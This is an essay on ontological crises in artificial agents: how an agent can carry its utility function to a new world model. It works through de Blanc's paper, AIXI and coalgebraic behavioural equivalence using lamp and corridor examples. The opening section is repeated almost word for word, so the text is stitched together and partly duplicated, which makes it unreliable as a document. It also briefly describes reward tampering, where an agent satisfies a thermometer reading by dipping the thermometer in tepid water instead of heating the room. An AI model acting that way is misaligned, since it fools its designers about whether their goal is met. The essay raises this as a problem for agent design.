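# Can category theory tell an agent how to carry its values into a new model of the world?

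## What is an ontological crisis, and what does category theory offer?

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goals refer to one model of the world and it comes to believe a different one. The problem belongs to decision theory and to agent foundations, a small field that tries to describe goal-directed systems exactly enough to prove things about them. Category theory is the part of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. One of its branches, coalgebra, has a single definition of behaviour that covers a very large range of systems. This suggests that the agent could resolve the crisis by looking in its new model for states that behave like the ones it used to value, and valuing those.

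Peter de Blanc described the problem under this name in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). By an agent he means any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. The agent predicts the results of its actions with a world model, which he calls an ontology. The model consists of the states the agent thinks the world can be in and the rules by which they change and produce observations. The agent ranks the results with a utility function, which gives each state a number, higher for states the agent prefers. When the agent replaces its old model $O_0$ with a better model $O_1$, its utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ is still defined only on states of $O_0$, but the agent no longer believes the world is in any of those states. It has no utilities for the outcomes it now expects, so it cannot plan until it gets some.

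His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a set temperature. This goal is easy to write down in the classical model, because the movement of the atoms determines the temperature, and the temperature determines the utility. The utility is therefore a function of how the atoms move. Then the agent learns quantum physics. Atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model need not contain them as basic items, so the old function no longer has the inputs it was defined on. Physicists have a quantum definition of temperature, but the agent has no rule for identifying that quantity as the successor of the old one.

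People go through something similar. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a believer whose aims came from a particular view of life and who, after losing faith in God, has to rebuild them without that view.

The programmer can sometimes write a second utility function for the second model. But as de Blanc points out, this requires understanding the model's states, which programmers usually do for a model they designed but may well not for one the agent learned from experience. Keeping the agent on its first model permanently would avoid the problem but leave the agent weak.

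### Utility on percepts alone

One part of the agent's picture stays put whatever happens to the rest: the set of sequences of inputs that it could receive. If the utility function takes only those sequences, no change of model can break it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, works this way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong in theories of rational action when the agent is itself part of the world it acts on, write its rule for choosing the action $a_k$ at step $k$ as

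$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer here, not a utility function. The last sum runs over the programs that, when fed the agent's actions, would print exactly the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Each of these programs has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length, so shorter programs get more weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums mean that the agent picks the best action at each step and averages over the observations and rewards that may follow.

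As evidence rules out some of the programs and favours others, AIXI's picture of the world can change completely. But no program appears inside the square bracket. AIXI values the sum of the numbers that arrive through its reward channel, and this sum has the same meaning under every hypothesis about where the numbers come from.

De Blanc grants that the approach avoids the crisis, and that humans and other animals rely partly on reinforcement of this sort. He still rejects it, because people who build an agent care about how it changes its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also comes from a system outside the utility function, and the agent may try to manipulate that system. In the temperature case, an agent that values a reading of 20 degrees does as well by putting the thermometer in a cup of tepid water as by heating the room. De Blanc wants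 the utility function to refer to the room itself, so it may need to be redefined whenever the agent's model of what a room is changes.

### Does a crisis have to happen?

There is a good argument that a textbook agent never has an ontological crisis. Suppose its utility function and its prior, the probabilities it starts with, use the same ontology, such as classical particles. The agent learns by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to the old one. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and no evidence can move the agent to a model outside its prior. If the prior is rich enough, the agent will find a way to explain quantum experiments in terms of classical particles, perhaps with a lot of hidden machinery. If it isn't, the agent's predictions will get worse and worse. In both cases the utility function still returns numbers, but they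 may no longer reflect what the designers wanted, because the "atoms" in a strained classical hypothesis need not correspond to anything in the world.

I think the argument is sound for the agent it describes, and it shows that a crisis takes more than a surprising discovery.

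## What is an ontological crisis, and what does category theory offer?

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goals refer to one model of the world and it comes to believe a different one. The problem belongs to decision theory and to agent foundations, a small field that tries to describe goal-directed systems exactly enough to prove things about them. Category theory studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. One of its branches, coalgebra, has a single definition of behaviour that covers a very large range of systems. This suggests that the agent could resolve the crisis by finding the states in its new model that behave like the ones it used to value, and valuing those.

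Peter de Blanc (2011) described the ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent, by which he means any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal, predicts the results of its actions with a world model, which he calls an ontology. An ontology is a set of states that the agent thinks the world can be in, with rules for how they change and produce observations. The agent ranks the results with a utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, which gives each state of its current model $O_0$ a number, higher for states it prefers. When the agent replaces $O_0$ with a better model $O_1$, the function $U$ is still defined only on states of $O_0$, but the agent no longer believes that the world is in any of those states. It has no numbers for the outcomes it now expects, and it cannot plan until it gets some.

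His example is an agent that is taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature. This goal is easy to write down in the classical model as a utility function of how the atoms move, since their movement determines the temperature. Then the agent learns quantum physics. Atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model need not contain them at all, so the old function no longer has a defined input. Physicists do have a quantum definition of temperature, but the agent has no rule for identifying that quantity in the new theory as the successor of the old one.

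People go through something similar. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their aims without the view of life those aims came from.

A programmer can sometimes write a second utility function for the second model. But as de Blanc points out, programmers have to understand a model's states to assign utilities to them by hand. They usually do if they designed the model, but may well not if the agent learned it from experience. Keeping the agent on its first model permanently would avoid the problem but leave the agent weak.

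### Utility on percepts alone

One part of the agent's picture stays put whatever happens to the rest: the set of input sequences that it could receive. If the utility function takes only those sequences, no change of model can break it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, works this way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong in theories of rational action when the agent is itself part of the world it acts on, write its rule for choosing the action $a_k$ at step $k$ as

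$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, and $U$ here is a universal computer, not a utility function. The last sum runs over the programs that would print the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when fed the agent's actions. Each of these programs has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length, so shorter programs count more. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums mean that the agent picks the best action at each step, averaging over the observations and rewards that may follow.

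As evidence rules out some of the programs and favours others, AIXI's picture of the world can change completely. But no program appears inside the square bracket. AIXI values the sum of the numbers that arrive through its reward channel, and this sum has the same meaning under every hypothesis about where the numbers come from.

De Blanc accepts that this approach avoids the crisis, and that humans and other animals rely partly on such reinforcement. He still rejects it, because people who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also comes from a system outside the utility function, which the agent may try to manipulate. In the temperature case, an agent that values a reading of 20 degrees does as well by putting the thermometer in a cup of tepid water as by heating the room. De Blanc wants the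 utility function to refer to the room itself, which leaves it vulnerable whenever the agent revises its model of what a room is.

### Does a crisis have to happen?

There is a good argument that a textbook agent never has an ontological crisis. Suppose its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function use the same ontology. The agent learns by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, so no evidence can move the agent to a model outside its prior. If the prior is rich enough, the agent will find a way to explain quantum experiments in terms of classical particles, perhaps with many hidden mechanisms. Otherwise, it will keep predicting badly. In both cases the utility function still returns numbers, but they may no longer track what the designers wanted, because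 the "atoms" in a strained classical hypothesis need not correspond to anything in the room.

The argument holds for the agent it describes, so a crisis requires a gap between the models the agent can come to believe and the models its utility function covers. A surprising discovery alone is not enough. De Blanc assumes such a gap, since his agent upgrades or replaces its ontology. A gap can also arise within a single prior. For example, an agent's prior might range over every computable world, as AIXI's does, while a programmer gives it a utility function that searches a model for atoms, computes the temperature from their motion, and returns zero if it finds none. Under the quantum hypotheses every state scores zero, so all actions tie. The agent's choices then depend on improbable hypotheses that still contain atoms. The agent detects no fault, but its behaviour no longer tracks the temperature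 of the room.

Demski and Garrabrant give another reason to doubt that real agents resemble the textbook one. They argue that an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. The true universe is then missing from the agent's hypotheses, and the agent has to revise its beliefs in ways Bayes' rule does not cover. Demski and Garrabrant list ontological crises among the open problems that follow.

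An agent that may use any model for prediction but must judge outcomes in its original ontology still faces the same problem. To judge an outcome that its new model predicts, it has to know which state in the original ontology that outcome corresponds to, so it needs a map from the new model to the old.

De Blanc proposed a way to compute such a map, though he called it ad hoc and noted that it covers only a certain class of models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter called the attempt to find specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology already involves so many hard philosophical problems. Coalgebra is directly relevant to the ad hoc character of the method, but it is much less clear whether it helps with the commenter's worry.

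### Coalgebra on a two-state lamp

A lamp with one button has two states, on and off. Its interface consists of the inputs it accepts and the outputs it shows, which are also called observables. The lamp has one input, press, and two outputs, lit and dark. It is lit when on and dark when off, and a press switches it from either state to the other.

The **functor** is the formal description of the type of one step of a system. For the lamp it is

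$$F(S) = \{\text{lit}, \text{dark}\} \times S$$

For any set of states $S$, $F(S)$ is the set of all pairs of an output and a next state. For the lamp's two states, the four pairs are (lit, on), (lit, off), (dark, on) and (dark, off). The functor specifies the form of a step but not which pair belongs to which state. A functor also has to act on maps. Given a map $f$ from $S$ to another set of states $T$, the map $F(f)$ sends the pair $(o, s)$ to $(o, f(s))$, which keeps the output the same and translates the next state.

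A system with a set of inputs $I$ and a set of outputs $O$ has the functor $O \times S^I$, where $S^I$ is the set of functions from inputs to next states. The lamp has a single input, so its $S^I$ is just $S$. If the next state is random, the functor uses a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state. De Blanc's models have random outputs as well as random next states, so their functor is $D(O) \times D(S)^I$, where $D(X)$ is the set of probability distributions on $X$. If several next states are possible but have no probabilities, the functor uses a set of next states.

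A **coalgebra** of $F$ is a set of states $S$ with a map $c: S \to F(S)$ that gives each state its one-step behaviour. The lamp is the coalgebra with

$$c(\text{on}) = (\text{lit}, \text{off}), \qquad c(\text{off}) = (\text{dark}, \text{on})$$

Now suppose that the agent opens the casing and finds a ratchet wheel with four positions, 0 to 3. Each press turns the wheel one position, from 3 back to 0, and current flows at 0 and 2. This is a new model with the same interface, and it is also a coalgebra of $F$:

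$$r(0) = (\text{lit}, 1), \quad r(1) = (\text{dark}, 2), \quad r(2) = (\text{lit}, 3), \quad r(3) = (\text{dark}, 0)$$

A **homomorphism** is a map between the states of two coalgebras of the same functor that preserves the one-step behaviour. Let $h$ send positions 0 and 2 to on, and positions 1 and 3 to off. In symbols the requirement is

$$c \circ h = F(h) \circ r$$

Translating a ratchet state and then taking a step in the lamp gives the same result as taking the step in the ratchet and then translating. For example, position 1 translates to off, and the lamp's step from off is (dark, on). The ratchet's step from position 1 is (dark, 2), which also translates to (dark, on). The same holds at the other three positions.

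A homomorphism must preserve transitions as well as outputs. A lamp with a burnt-out bulb has one state, dead, which is dark and stays dead after a press. Mapping dead to a working lamp's off state preserves the output, but a press changes off to on and leaves dead unchanged, so the map is not a homomorphism.

Direction also matters, because there is no homomorphism from the lamp to the ratchet. Two presses return the lamp to its starting state, so a homomorphism would have to map that state to a ratchet state that also returns after two presses, but the ratchet takes four presses to return.

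Two states, in the same system or in different ones, are **behaviourally equivalent** if some homomorphisms send them to the same state. The map $h$ sends positions 0 and 2 to the lamp's state on, so they are equivalent to each other. They are also equivalent to the lamp's state on, because the identity map sends that state to itself. Computer scientists often use bisimilarity instead. Two states are bisimilar if they belong to a set of pairs in which paired states show the same output and every input leads from each pair to a pair in the set. De Blanc borrows from this notion, which coincides with behavioural equivalence for the functors used here.

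Checking for equivalence by hunting for suitable homomorphisms would be tedious. The **final coalgebra** removes the need. It is a coalgebra $Z$ of $F$ that receives exactly one homomorphism from every coalgebra of $F$. For the lamp's functor, $Z$ is the set of all infinite sequences of lit and dark, and one step of a sequence shows its first entry and moves on to the remainder:

$$\zeta(z_0, z_1, z_2, \dots) = (z_0, (z_1, z_2, \dots))$$

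The unique homomorphism into $Z$ is the **behaviour map**, written beh. It sends a state to the outputs that the system would show after no presses, one press, two presses and so on:

$$\text{beh}(\text{on}) = (\text{lit}, \text{dark}, \text{lit}, \text{dark}, \dots), \qquad \text{beh}(\text{off}) = (\text{dark}, \text{lit}, \text{dark}, \text{lit}, \dots)$$

There can be only one homomorphism. It has to preserve outputs, which determines the first entry of each state's sequence. It also has to preserve the step, so the rest of the sequence must be the one that belongs to the next state, whose first entry is determined in the same way. Position 0 of the ratchet gets the same sequence as the state *on*, and the burnt-out lamp gets the sequence that is dark at every step.

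Given the final coalgebra $Z$, two states $s$ and $t$ are behaviourally equivalent exactly when beh sends them to the same element of $Z$. If beh sends them to the same element, the behaviour maps of their systems are the homomorphisms that the definition requires. Conversely, suppose that homomorphisms $f$ and $g$ send $s$ and $t$ to the same state $u$. Following $f$ with the behaviour map of $u$'s system gives a homomorphism from $s$'s system to $Z$. The only such homomorphism is the behaviour map of $s$'s system, so $s$ has the same behaviour as $u$. By the same reasoning, so does $t$.

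The elements of $Z$ are therefore the possible behaviours for the functor, each occurring once. Some functors have no final coalgebra. For example, none exists if open choice may range over any set of next states, because $Z$ would have to match one-to-one with $F(Z)$, and by Cantor's theorem a set always has more subsets than elements. A final coalgebra does exist if each choice is limited to finitely many options.

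Behaviour in this sense contains more information than the stream of percepts on which AIXI's utility depends. When there are several possible inputs, an element of $Z$ gives an output for every finite sequence of inputs, including sequences the agent will never try. For example, a warm room and a cold room with its thermometer in tepid water may show the same reading now, but they have different behaviours if some action, such as lifting the thermometer out, would make the readings differ.

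### The proposal and the objection

The proposal is to give each state of $O_1$ the utility of the state of $O_0$ that behaves like it. It applies to any two models that are coalgebras of the same functor. It doesn't use the labels on the states, and a theorem about homomorphisms determines when the transfer works. If this is right, the agent doesn't need a hand-made translation between its old physics and its new one.

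The objection is that somebody must choose the functor, the observables and the maps, and these choices determine which states behave alike. If the modeller had included the ratchet wheel's position among the outputs, positions 0 and 2 would not be equivalent, and an agent could value one above the other. On this view, the choice of outputs determines which differences can matter to value, and the mathematics only carries that choice from one model to the next.

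## How does a shared notion of behaviour carry utility from one model to another?

Suppose someone has already chosen the functor and the outputs, so that the old model and the new one are both coalgebras of the same $F$, and suppose that $F$ has a final coalgebra $Z$. The agent can then attach its utility to behaviours instead of states. It needs a function $u: Z \to \mathbb{R}$, which gives every possible behaviour a number. To value a state $s$ of any model $S$, it finds the state's behaviour and reads off the number:

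$$U_S(s) = u(\text{beh}_S(s))$$

The lamp's behaviours are sequences of lit and dark. An agent that wants only light can let $u$ be 1 for sequences that begin with lit and 0 for the rest. This gives it utilities for both states of the lamp, the four positions of the ratchet, the burnt-out lamp and any other model of a one-button lamp it may later adopt.

### The transfer theorem

Utilities built in this way agree along every homomorphism. If $h: S \to T$ is a homomorphism, then for every state $s$ of $S$

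$$U_T(h(s)) = U_S(s)$$

The equation holds because homomorphisms preserve behaviour. Applying $h$ and then $\text{beh}_T$ is a homomorphism from $S$ to $Z$, and $\text{beh}_S$ is the only one, so $\text{beh}_T(h(s)) = \text{beh}_S(s)$ for every $s$. Applying $u$ to both sides gives the equation.

The converse also holds. Suppose every coalgebra $S$ of $F$ has a utility function $U_S$, chosen by any method, and these functions agree along every homomorphism. Then there is exactly one function $u$ on $Z$ such that $U_S = u \circ \text{beh}_S$ for every $S$. Since $Z$ is itself a coalgebra of $F$, it has a utility function $U_Z$, and we can take $u = U_Z$. The behaviour map $\text{beh}_S$ is a homomorphism from $S$ to $Z$, so agreement along it gives $U_S = U_Z \circ \text{beh}_S$. No other $u$ works, because the only homomorphism from $Z$ to itself is the identity, so $\text{beh}_Z$ is the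 identity and the formula for $S = Z$ gives $U_Z = u$.

An agent therefore has to value behaviours or else let some homomorphism change the utility of a state. It has good reason to avoid the second option. A homomorphism from the new model to the old one preserves every output and transition, so the two models make the same predictions about anything the agent can do and see. They differ only in how they describe the states behind the outputs. If the homomorphism changed utilities, the agent could prefer different actions depending on which model it used, even though both models predict the same observations for each action.

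The result also covers a long series of revisions. Suppose an agent moves from $O_0$ to $O_1$ and then to $O_2$, with a homomorphism from each new model to the one before. The agent will get the same utilities whether it carries them over in two steps or directly, using any homomorphism from $O_2$ to $O_0$. With hand-made translations, each step could introduce a small arbitrary choice, and these could add up.

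The proof does not depend on the values being numbers, so it would also carry colours or names from model to model. The theorem therefore gives no guidance on which behaviours are worth having, and $u$ must already include everything the agent cares about.

### A lamp with two supply wires

Suppose the agent's old model is the two-state lamp, with utility 1 for on and 0 for off. It then learns that the lamp draws its current from one of two wires, red or blue, and that pressing the button never changes the wire. The new model has four states, and its step map $w$ is

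$$w(\text{on}, \text{red}) = (\text{lit}, (\text{off}, \text{red})), \qquad w(\text{off}, \text{red}) = (\text{dark}, (\text{on}, \text{red}))$$

$$w(\text{on}, \text{blue}) = (\text{lit}, (\text{off}, \text{blue})), \qquad w(\text{off}, \text{blue}) = (\text{dark}, (\text{on}, \text{blue}))$$

Let $h$ be the map that forgets the wire. From (on, blue), the new model outputs lit and moves to (off, blue). The old model, starting from $h$(on, blue) = on, also outputs lit and moves to off, which is $h$(off, blue). The other three states work the same way, so $h$ is a homomorphism. Both lit states get utility 1 and both dark states get 0. The agent can go on wanting the lamp lit without deciding whether the old state "on" meant the red wire or the blue one.

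The transfer works for chance too. For a lamp with random steps the functor is $O \times D(S)$, and the map $D(h)$ takes a probability distribution on new states and adds up the probabilities of the states that $h$ merges. Suppose that in the old model a press always turns a lit lamp off, but lights a dark one with probability only 0.9. In the new model the lamp connects to a wire at random when it lights. From off, a press leads to (on, red) with probability 0.6, to (on, blue) with probability 0.3, and back to off with probability 0.1. Forgetting the wire is still a homomorphism, because 0.6 and 0.3 add up to the old 0.9. The expected utility of a press from off is

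$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

in the new model, and $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$ in the old. The agreement isn't a coincidence. States that $h$ merges have the same utility, so only their total probability matters. This is true at every later step as well, so any plan that depends only on the outputs has the same expected utility in both models. The agent's decisions carry over along with its utilities.

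If instead a lamp on the blue wire sometimes stayed lit after a press while one on the red wire never did, $h$ would not be a homomorphism, because it would merge two lit states that the agent could eventually tell apart by observation.

### When is the map into the old model unique?

The agent could also do without $Z$ and pull its old utility back along a homomorphism $h: O_1 \to O_0$, setting $U_1 = U_0 \circ h$. If there is more than one such map, $U_1$ may depend on which one the agent uses.

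If no two states of $O_0$ behave alike, there is at most one homomorphism from $O_1$ to $O_0$. Suppose $h$ and $k$ are two such homomorphisms. Both preserve behaviour, so $h(t)$ and $k(t)$ behave alike for every $t$, which means $h(t) = k(t)$. Uniqueness can also be proved without a final coalgebra. Rutten (2000), in *Universal coalgebra*, the paper that set out coalgebra as a general theory of systems, proved that for any two homomorphisms out of the same system, the pairs $(h(t), k(t))$ form a bisimulation. The paired states are therefore bisimilar, so they must be identical if the old model has no distinct bisimilar states.

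If some old states do behave alike, there may be several maps, and they may give different utilities. In the reverse of the wiring example, the agent starts with the four-state model and believes that the red wire comes from a solar panel and the blue one from a coal plant. It gives (on, red) utility 1 and the other three states 0. It then learns that there is only one wire, so its new model is the two-state lamp. There are exactly two homomorphisms from the lamp to the four-state model. One sends on to (on, red) and off to (off, red), and the other uses the blue states. (A mixture of the two fails because a press never changes the wire.) The state on gets utility 1 under the red map and 0 under the blue map, and nothing in the two models favours either map.

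But the agent can run into this trouble only if its old utility treats states that behave alike differently. An **invariant utility** is a utility function that gives behaviourally equivalent states the same number. Any two homomorphisms $h$ and $k$ send each new state to old states that behave alike, so an invariant $U_0$ gives both old states the same number. If the agent had valued light from either wire equally, it would not have mattered which map it used.

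A homomorphism into the old model may also fail to exist. If no two old states behave alike, a homomorphism exists exactly when every behaviour in the new model already occurs in the old. But the agent doesn't always need one. Suppose it believes in the ratchet with four positions and then discovers that the wheel has six, alternately lit and dark. Neither wheel has a homomorphism to the other, because four presses return only the small wheel to where it started, and six presses return only the large one. But all the lit positions on both wheels behave alike (lit, dark, lit, dark, and so on), and all the dark positions behave alike too. An invariant utility on the four positions therefore fixes the utility of all six.

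If only some of the new states behave like old ones, those states still form a closed region. Behaviourally equivalent states have equivalent transitions, so any action from a state with an old counterpart leads to another state with one. Once the agent is in that region, it can plan using the old utility function, which covers every state it can reach. The old function assigns no utility to states outside the region.

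### One definition for many kinds of system

So far the systems have been lamps, but the proof of the theorem does not depend on the form of $F$. It uses only homomorphisms and the fact that there is exactly one from each system to $Z$. Rutten's paper aims at this kind of generality. It shows that deterministic machines, systems that can terminate, automata, graphs and non-deterministic systems are all coalgebras, each for its own functor, and proves the basic facts about homomorphisms and bisimulations once for all of them. Rutten thought the theory was useful for clearing away routine detail and showing similarities between systems that look different. He did not expect it to yield difficult theorems about any particular kind of system.

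Once the functor is in place, the general definition of behavioural equivalence gives a specific one for each type of system:

| System | One step, $F(S)$ | Two states behave alike when |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with inputs and outputs | $O \times S^I$ | they show the same output, and each input takes them to states that behave alike |
| Non-deterministic system with labelled moves | $P_{\text{fin}}(A \times S)$ | each move from one has a counterpart from the other, with the same label, and the two moves end in states that behave alike |
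| Markov chain with outputs | $O \times D(S)$ | they show the same output and have the same probability of moving into each class of states that behave alike |
| Markov decision process with rewards | $\mathbb{R} \times D(S)^I$ | they give the same reward and, for each action, have the same probability of moving into each class |
| Partially observable Markov decision process | $D(O) \times D(S)^I$ | they have the same probability of showing each output and, for each action, of moving into each class |

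Here $P_{\text{fin}}(X)$ is the set of finite subsets of $X$, and $A$ is the set of labels. A Markov chain moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In a Markov decision process, an agent also chooses an action at each step and collects rewards. In the partially observable kind, the agent sees only outputs that give partial information about the state. The conditions in the last column are circular, since "behave alike" appears on both sides, so the relation meant is the largest one that satisfies them.

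The states can also form a continuum, which matters for an agent whose models come from physics. *Expressivity of bisimulation pseudometrics over analytic state spaces* (2025) treats Markov decision processes on continuous spaces, with rewards between 0 and 1, as coalgebras over measurable spaces rather than plain sets.

Feys, Hansen and Moss (2018) brought value into this picture. According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), they wrote a Markov decision process as a coalgebra $S \to \mathbb{R} \times D(S)^I$ and characterised its long-term discounted value by a uniqueness property, with a proof method based on Banach's fixpoint theorem. The connection to transfer is easy to work out. Write $r(s)$ for the reward at $s$, $t(s, a)$ for the distribution over next states after action $a$, and $\gamma < 1$ for the discount factor, which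 makes later rewards count for less. The best value obtainable from $s$ satisfies

$$V_S(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} t(s, a)(s') \, V_S(s')$$

If the rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions, the equation has exactly one bounded solution by Banach's theorem. Let $h$ be a homomorphism from $S$ to another decision process $T$. It preserves rewards and the total probability of each group of merged states, so $V_T \circ h$ is a bounded solution of the equation for $S$ and must equal $V_S$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this gives every process of the type a value function, and the values agree along every homomorphism. By the converse half of the transfer theorem, long-term value must then be a function of behaviour. The standard way of scoring outcomes in decision theory and reinforcement learning therefore already transfers between models, but here the rewards are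 part of the functor, so somebody has already decided what counts as rewarding.

Mahadevan (2025), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras*, extends the programme to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards without knowing the probabilities in advance. He lists thirteen types of system, mostly probabilistic, as coalgebras, and builds their functors from a few parts such as constants, products, sets of subsets and probability distributions. He also notes that several notions of bisimulation from the reinforcement learning literature are special cases of the coalgebraic one. His larger claim is that finding a value function amounts to finding a final coalgebra. I would rely on the list more than on that claim, since he describes the paper as a draft under revision that puts intuition ahead of rigour. The transfer of value needs only the uniqueness argument above.

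A uniform definition of behavioural equivalence doesn't suit every purpose. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) applies coalgebra to the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input. It models the world and the brain's picture of it as two partially observable decision processes without rewards, and examines in what sense they could match. Behavioural equivalence is attractive here because the picture need not be a copy of the world. But the paper rejects the version in the last row of the table as too strict, because it still compares the transitions of individual hidden states.

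Two more lamps show the problem. Both are dark at first and after one press. After the second press, each is either lit for good or dark for good, with equal probability. In one lamp, a coin toss at the second press decides which. In the other, the toss happens at the first press and a hidden part stores the result. The outputs have exactly the same probabilities, but the starting states are not behaviourally equivalent, because only the second lamp's outcome is fixed after one press. An agent could never tell which lamp it had, yet the transfer theorem would allow it to value them differently.

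The paper's last proposal is to treat probability distributions over hidden states as the states of a new system and compare those. This makes the two lamps equivalent, but it also equates some systems that an agent could tell apart, because the new system records only the probability of each output at each step. For example, a lamp with an even chance of being permanently lit or permanently dark counts as equivalent to one that flickers at random, with an even chance of being lit at every step, although a few presses would usually tell them apart. So there are at least two precise notions of behaviour for systems with hidden chance, and neither quite matches what an agent could observe.

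Bisimilarity and behavioural equivalence may also differ for less familiar functors. Zarrad and Gumm note in *Transitivity and Difunctionality of Bisimulations* that the two agree in many classical models but not in general, and that behavioural equivalence (which they call observational equivalence) is often more useful because it is transitive. The transfer theorem is about homomorphisms, so behavioural equivalence is the relevant notion.

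### Systems with no final coalgebra

The theorem assumed that $Z$ exists, which it doesn't for $P(S)$, the functor for open choice among any set of next states. The obstacle was that $Z$ has to match one-to-one with $F(Z)$. This requirement, usually credited to the mathematician Joachim Lambek, holds for every final coalgebra, and the step map $\zeta: Z \to F(Z)$ provides the match. To see why, notice that the set $F(Z)$ is itself a coalgebra, with step map $F(\zeta)$, so there is a homomorphism $b: F(Z) \to Z$. The map $\zeta$ is a homomorphism from $Z$ to $F(Z)$, so $b \circ \zeta$ is a homomorphism from $Z$ to itself, and must be the identity. Since $b$ is a homomorphism,

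$$\zeta \circ b = F(b) \circ F(\zeta) = F(b \circ \zeta) = F(\text{id}) = \text{id}$$

So $b$ is the inverse of $\zeta$. For $F = P$ this contradicts Cantor's theorem. Given any map $g$ from $Z$ to its subsets, the set of $z$ that don't belong to $g(z)$ is not a value of $g$.

Without $Z$, the agent can't write down a single function $u$ on a set of all possible behaviours, but it can still compare any two particular models. Rutten showed that any two systems can be put side by side to form a single system, and that for functors such as $P$, merging all the bisimilar states of that system gives another system. Both of the original systems have homomorphisms into the merged one. An invariant utility on $O_0$ therefore passes to the merged states that come from $O_0$, and from there to any state of $O_1$ that maps to one of them.

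Two other remedies keep $Z$. The agent can restrict itself to choices among finitely many options, as in the table, or it can let the collection of behaviours be a class, which may be too large to be a set. Mahadevan cites a 1989 theorem of Aczel and Mendler that every set-based functor has a final coalgebra if one works with classes.

A final coalgebra can also exist and be useless. For a Markov decision process with no outputs or rewards, the functor is $D(S)^I$, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* points out that $Z$ then has a single element. All states of all such systems behave alike because no outputs distinguish them. The only utility functions that agree along every homomorphism are then constant, which gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another. The theorem still holds, but it can only carry distinctions that show up in the outputs.

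### Who defends the argument

No author appears to have defended the whole argument in print. Rutten supplies the general theory of systems but doesn't discuss agents or values. Feys, Hansen and Moss show how value fits into this theory when the rewards are part of the system, but they study how to solve a given decision process, not how to change from one to another. Mahadevan studies learning. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* compares an agent's model with its environment but has no utility function to transfer. Of these authors, only de Blanc writes about the ontological crisis itself. The idea that an agent should have preferences over classes of environments that behave alike also appears in informal discussions of agent foundations, but without the theorem or its proof.

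## What if no state of the new model behaves exactly like an old one?

The transfer theorem requires exact agreement, and de Blanc's main example has none. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

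Common sense suggests that the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc wants a procedure that reaches this answer without a programmer writing it in, so he searches for the map between the two models that comes closest to preserving behaviour.

### Fitting a map by search

De Blanc calls the agent's actions motor symbols and its observations sensor symbols. He treats both sets of symbols as fixed features of the agent's body, so he doesn't consider new sensors or motors. A model consists of a transition matrix $T^x$ for each motor symbol $x$ and one output matrix $A$. Column $j$ of $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state when the agent does $x$ in state $j$. Column $j$ of $A$ gives the probability of each sensor symbol in state $j$.

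The map $\phi$ goes from $O_1$ to $O_0$ and sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. As a matrix it has a row for each old state and a column for each new one. The agent's new utility function is $U \circ \phi$, which gives a new state the average utility of the old states it maps to. (Whether an agent should compose its utility with a map at all is a separate question.)

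He asks three things of $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical up to relabelling, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be an isomorphism.

The last condition is the useful one. He expects it to hold often, because two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

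To measure "nearly", he adds a map $\phi^{-1}$ from $O_0$ to $O_1$, which need not be a true inverse. The two maps allow a detour. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, take a step there, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the detour gives nearly the same probabilities as a step in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations. The search minimises the sum of the mismatches:

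$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

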